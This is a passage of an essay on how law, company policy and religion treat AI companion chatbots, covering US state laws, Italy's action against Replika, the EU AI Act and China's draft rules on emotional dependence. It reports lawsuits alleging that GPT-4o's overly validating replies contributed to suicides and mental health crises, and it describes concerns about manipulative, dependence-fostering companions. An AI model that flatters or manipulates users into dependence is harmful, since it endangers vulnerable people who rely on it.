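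Some companies would rather help write the rules than fight them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to word state safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though it is named after a boy whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. The company said the law combines protection with "continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

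### Italy, the European Union and China

Italy acted against a companion app before any American state did, using a general law on personal data. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. The authority did not object to adults having an AI partner, but Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play worldwide that same month, so the order may also have affected adults outside Italy. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and had not explained its practices clearly.

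The European Union has no specific law on AI companions, but two parts of its AI Act apply to them. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 companies must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers adults as well as children, but a regulator would have to prove manipulation or exploitation, as well as actual or likely harm. Manipulation might be hard to prove if a lonely user says his companion is the best thing in his life.

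In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more direct limits on attachment. Its draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotion would require companies to look for signs of dependence and intervene if a user became addicted. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a human take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. The duties to monitor dependence and intervene would cover adults too, whereas most American laws restrict designs that foster dependence only when the user is a minor.

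### Company rules on age and sex

For adults who want erotic conversation, a company's policy is often a bigger obstacle than the law. Companies can also change their policies overnight, without a vote.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect in late November, before California's first law on AI companions did. The company was facing lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children. Meta also tightened its rules that year, after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

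Companies have been less consistent about adults. Elon Musk's company xAI released a flirtatious animated companion called Ani in the summer of 2025. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI then postponed the change.

Apple's app store bans apps with overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google's bans AI apps whose main purpose is sexual gratification. Companies that want their companion apps to reach most phone users therefore have to keep sex in the background or offer it only on their websites. But enforcement is uneven. When Ani appeared, Apple's store rated the app that included her as suitable for 12-year-olds.

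Lawsuits can lead companies to withdraw a companion from adults too. Inyoung Cheong writes in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, while facing eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly validating replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Many users protested, as they had when the company first replaced the model in 2025. No legislature had banned adults from using GPT-4o, but the threat of damages may have influenced OpenAI's decision to withdraw it from all of them.

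### Is an AI companion a relationship or a product?

In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, the legal scholar Clare Huntington thinks lawmakers should learn from the law of human relationships. Family law shows that the state often has good reasons to intervene in relationships that many people regard as private, such as protecting someone from an abusive partner. Huntington argues that the same reasons apply when the partner is an AI. Family law is also meant to correct imbalances of power, and the company that controls a companion has obvious power over a lonely user. Human therapists need a licence, so she questions why companies can market therapy chatbots without a similar check.

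Huntington's article also has a lesson for campaigners. Family law in the United States is mostly state law, and people accept rules protecting minors more readily than rules for adults. The laws of 2025 and 2026 fit that pattern closely.

The comparison with family law has limits. When a court intervenes in a violent marriage, it restrains one partner to protect the other. With an AI companion, the court would have to restrain the company, and the user would often object. The woman who cried when her AI husband rejected her after an update did not want protection from him. Consumer law might deal with some of these problems more simply, for example by requiring companies to give notice before they change or close a companion.

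*Sex Lex Machina*, an older essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, suggests that the power to regulate sex robots depends on how lawmakers classify sex with a robot. If it is a form of masturbation, the state has little justification for interfering. If it is an intimate relationship, privacy still matters, but so do the concerns of family law. If it resembles sex without consent, a ban is easier to defend. The same choice arises with chatbots, since erotic role-play could count as reading, as a relationship or as practice in using someone who can't refuse.

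The first argument for leaving adults alone is privacy. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the US Supreme Court held that a person may possess obscene material at home, and in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) it struck down laws against private sex between consenting adults of the same sex. Talking to a chatbot at home affects other people less than the conduct in either case. The harm a ban would prevent is also unclear, since the best randomised trial found no detectable difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots. *Sex Lex Machina* mentions that sex robots might give some people a safe outlet or teach them to treat partners better, but concludes that nobody yet knows.

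This argument protects the user better than the company. An adult can be free to love a chatbot while the law forbids its maker to exploit that love, just as gamblers may bet while the state regulates casinos. Age checks are harder to classify because they restrict the company and also burden the user. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required age checks on pornographic websites, so similar checks for sexually explicit chatbots would probably be upheld. New York's ban on chatbots offering minors personal opinions looks more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, since most opinions are not about sex.

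Whether the law should recognise relationships with AI is a separate question from whether people should be free to have them. Cheong imagines a novelist, Brad, who has lived with an AI called Amer for decades and has adopted his orphaned nephew. As his health declines, Brad wants Amer to make his medical decisions and to look after the boy if he dies, but the law doesn't allow it. Cheong still would not let them marry, because society supports marriages partly for what they give back to the community. Recognising AI marriages could also turn people into isolated customers of businesses that profit from their loneliness. Opponents of same-sex marriage also appealed to the needs of the community, but same-sex couples can raise children, care for in-laws and look after each other in old age.

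### Religious teaching

In his January 2026 message for the Catholic Church's World Communications Day, Pope Leo XIV warned that chatbots that are always available and overly affectionate can quietly shape people's emotions and intrude on their intimate lives. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document on artificial and human intelligence issued under Pope Francis, says that AI can imitate empathy but can't feel it, and that presenting an AI as a person is wrong. It warns that people who replace their relationships with God and each other with technology risk ending up with a lifeless copy. These objections don't depend on sex, so they also apply to a chatbot used only for friendship.

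Some Protestants have focused more on sex. In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm affirmed that sex belongs in marriage between a man and a woman, and rejected sexual pleasure as a reason to develop or use AI. By that standard, AI erotica would be wrong for married people, and for single people too, much as premarital sex is.

Religious leaders may affect what their followers feel able to admit more than what they do. Pope Paul VI rejected the Pill in 1968, but most American Catholics went on to use contraception the Church forbade. A Catholic with an AI companion might likewise keep both the companion and the faith without mentioning the companion at church.

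### How a rule can make a practice respectable

From 2027, California and New York will regulate whether a chatbot may flirt with a 15-year-old, remember her secrets or tell her she is wonderful, so "without explicit regulation" doesn't describe how minors use AI companions. The phrase is partly accurate for adults. The law leaves them free to form whatever attachment they like and doesn't require anyone to approve, but it increasingly regulates the products, and companies decide how much sex and affection those products offer.

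Rules can still affect approval, because a law that sets conditions for selling something implies that selling it is acceptable if the seller meets them. New York's 2025 law lists romantic AI relationships alongside friendships and requires only reminders and a crisis plan. A company that complies can tell worried customers that its product meets the state's safety standards. If the rules prevent some of the worst harm to teenagers, they will also remove some of the strongest arguments against companions for adults. Legislators don't have to intend this, just as those who widened access to the Pill did not have to endorse sex between unmarried people.

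Regulation can also mark something as dangerous or shameful. American cigarette packs have carried health warnings since 1966, and smoking became much less respectable over the following decades. Pornography is legal for adults and restricted for children, yet most Americans still call it morally wrong. An age limit could give AI romance a reputation more like that of pornography than that of online dating.

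Because the state laws start at different times, researchers might eventually learn which effect is stronger by comparing opinion in early and late states, as economists did with access to the Pill. But a company may find it easier to offer the same chatbot everywhere than to build a version for each state. People in states without a law would then get the reminders and age checks too, and the comparison would miss much of the effect.
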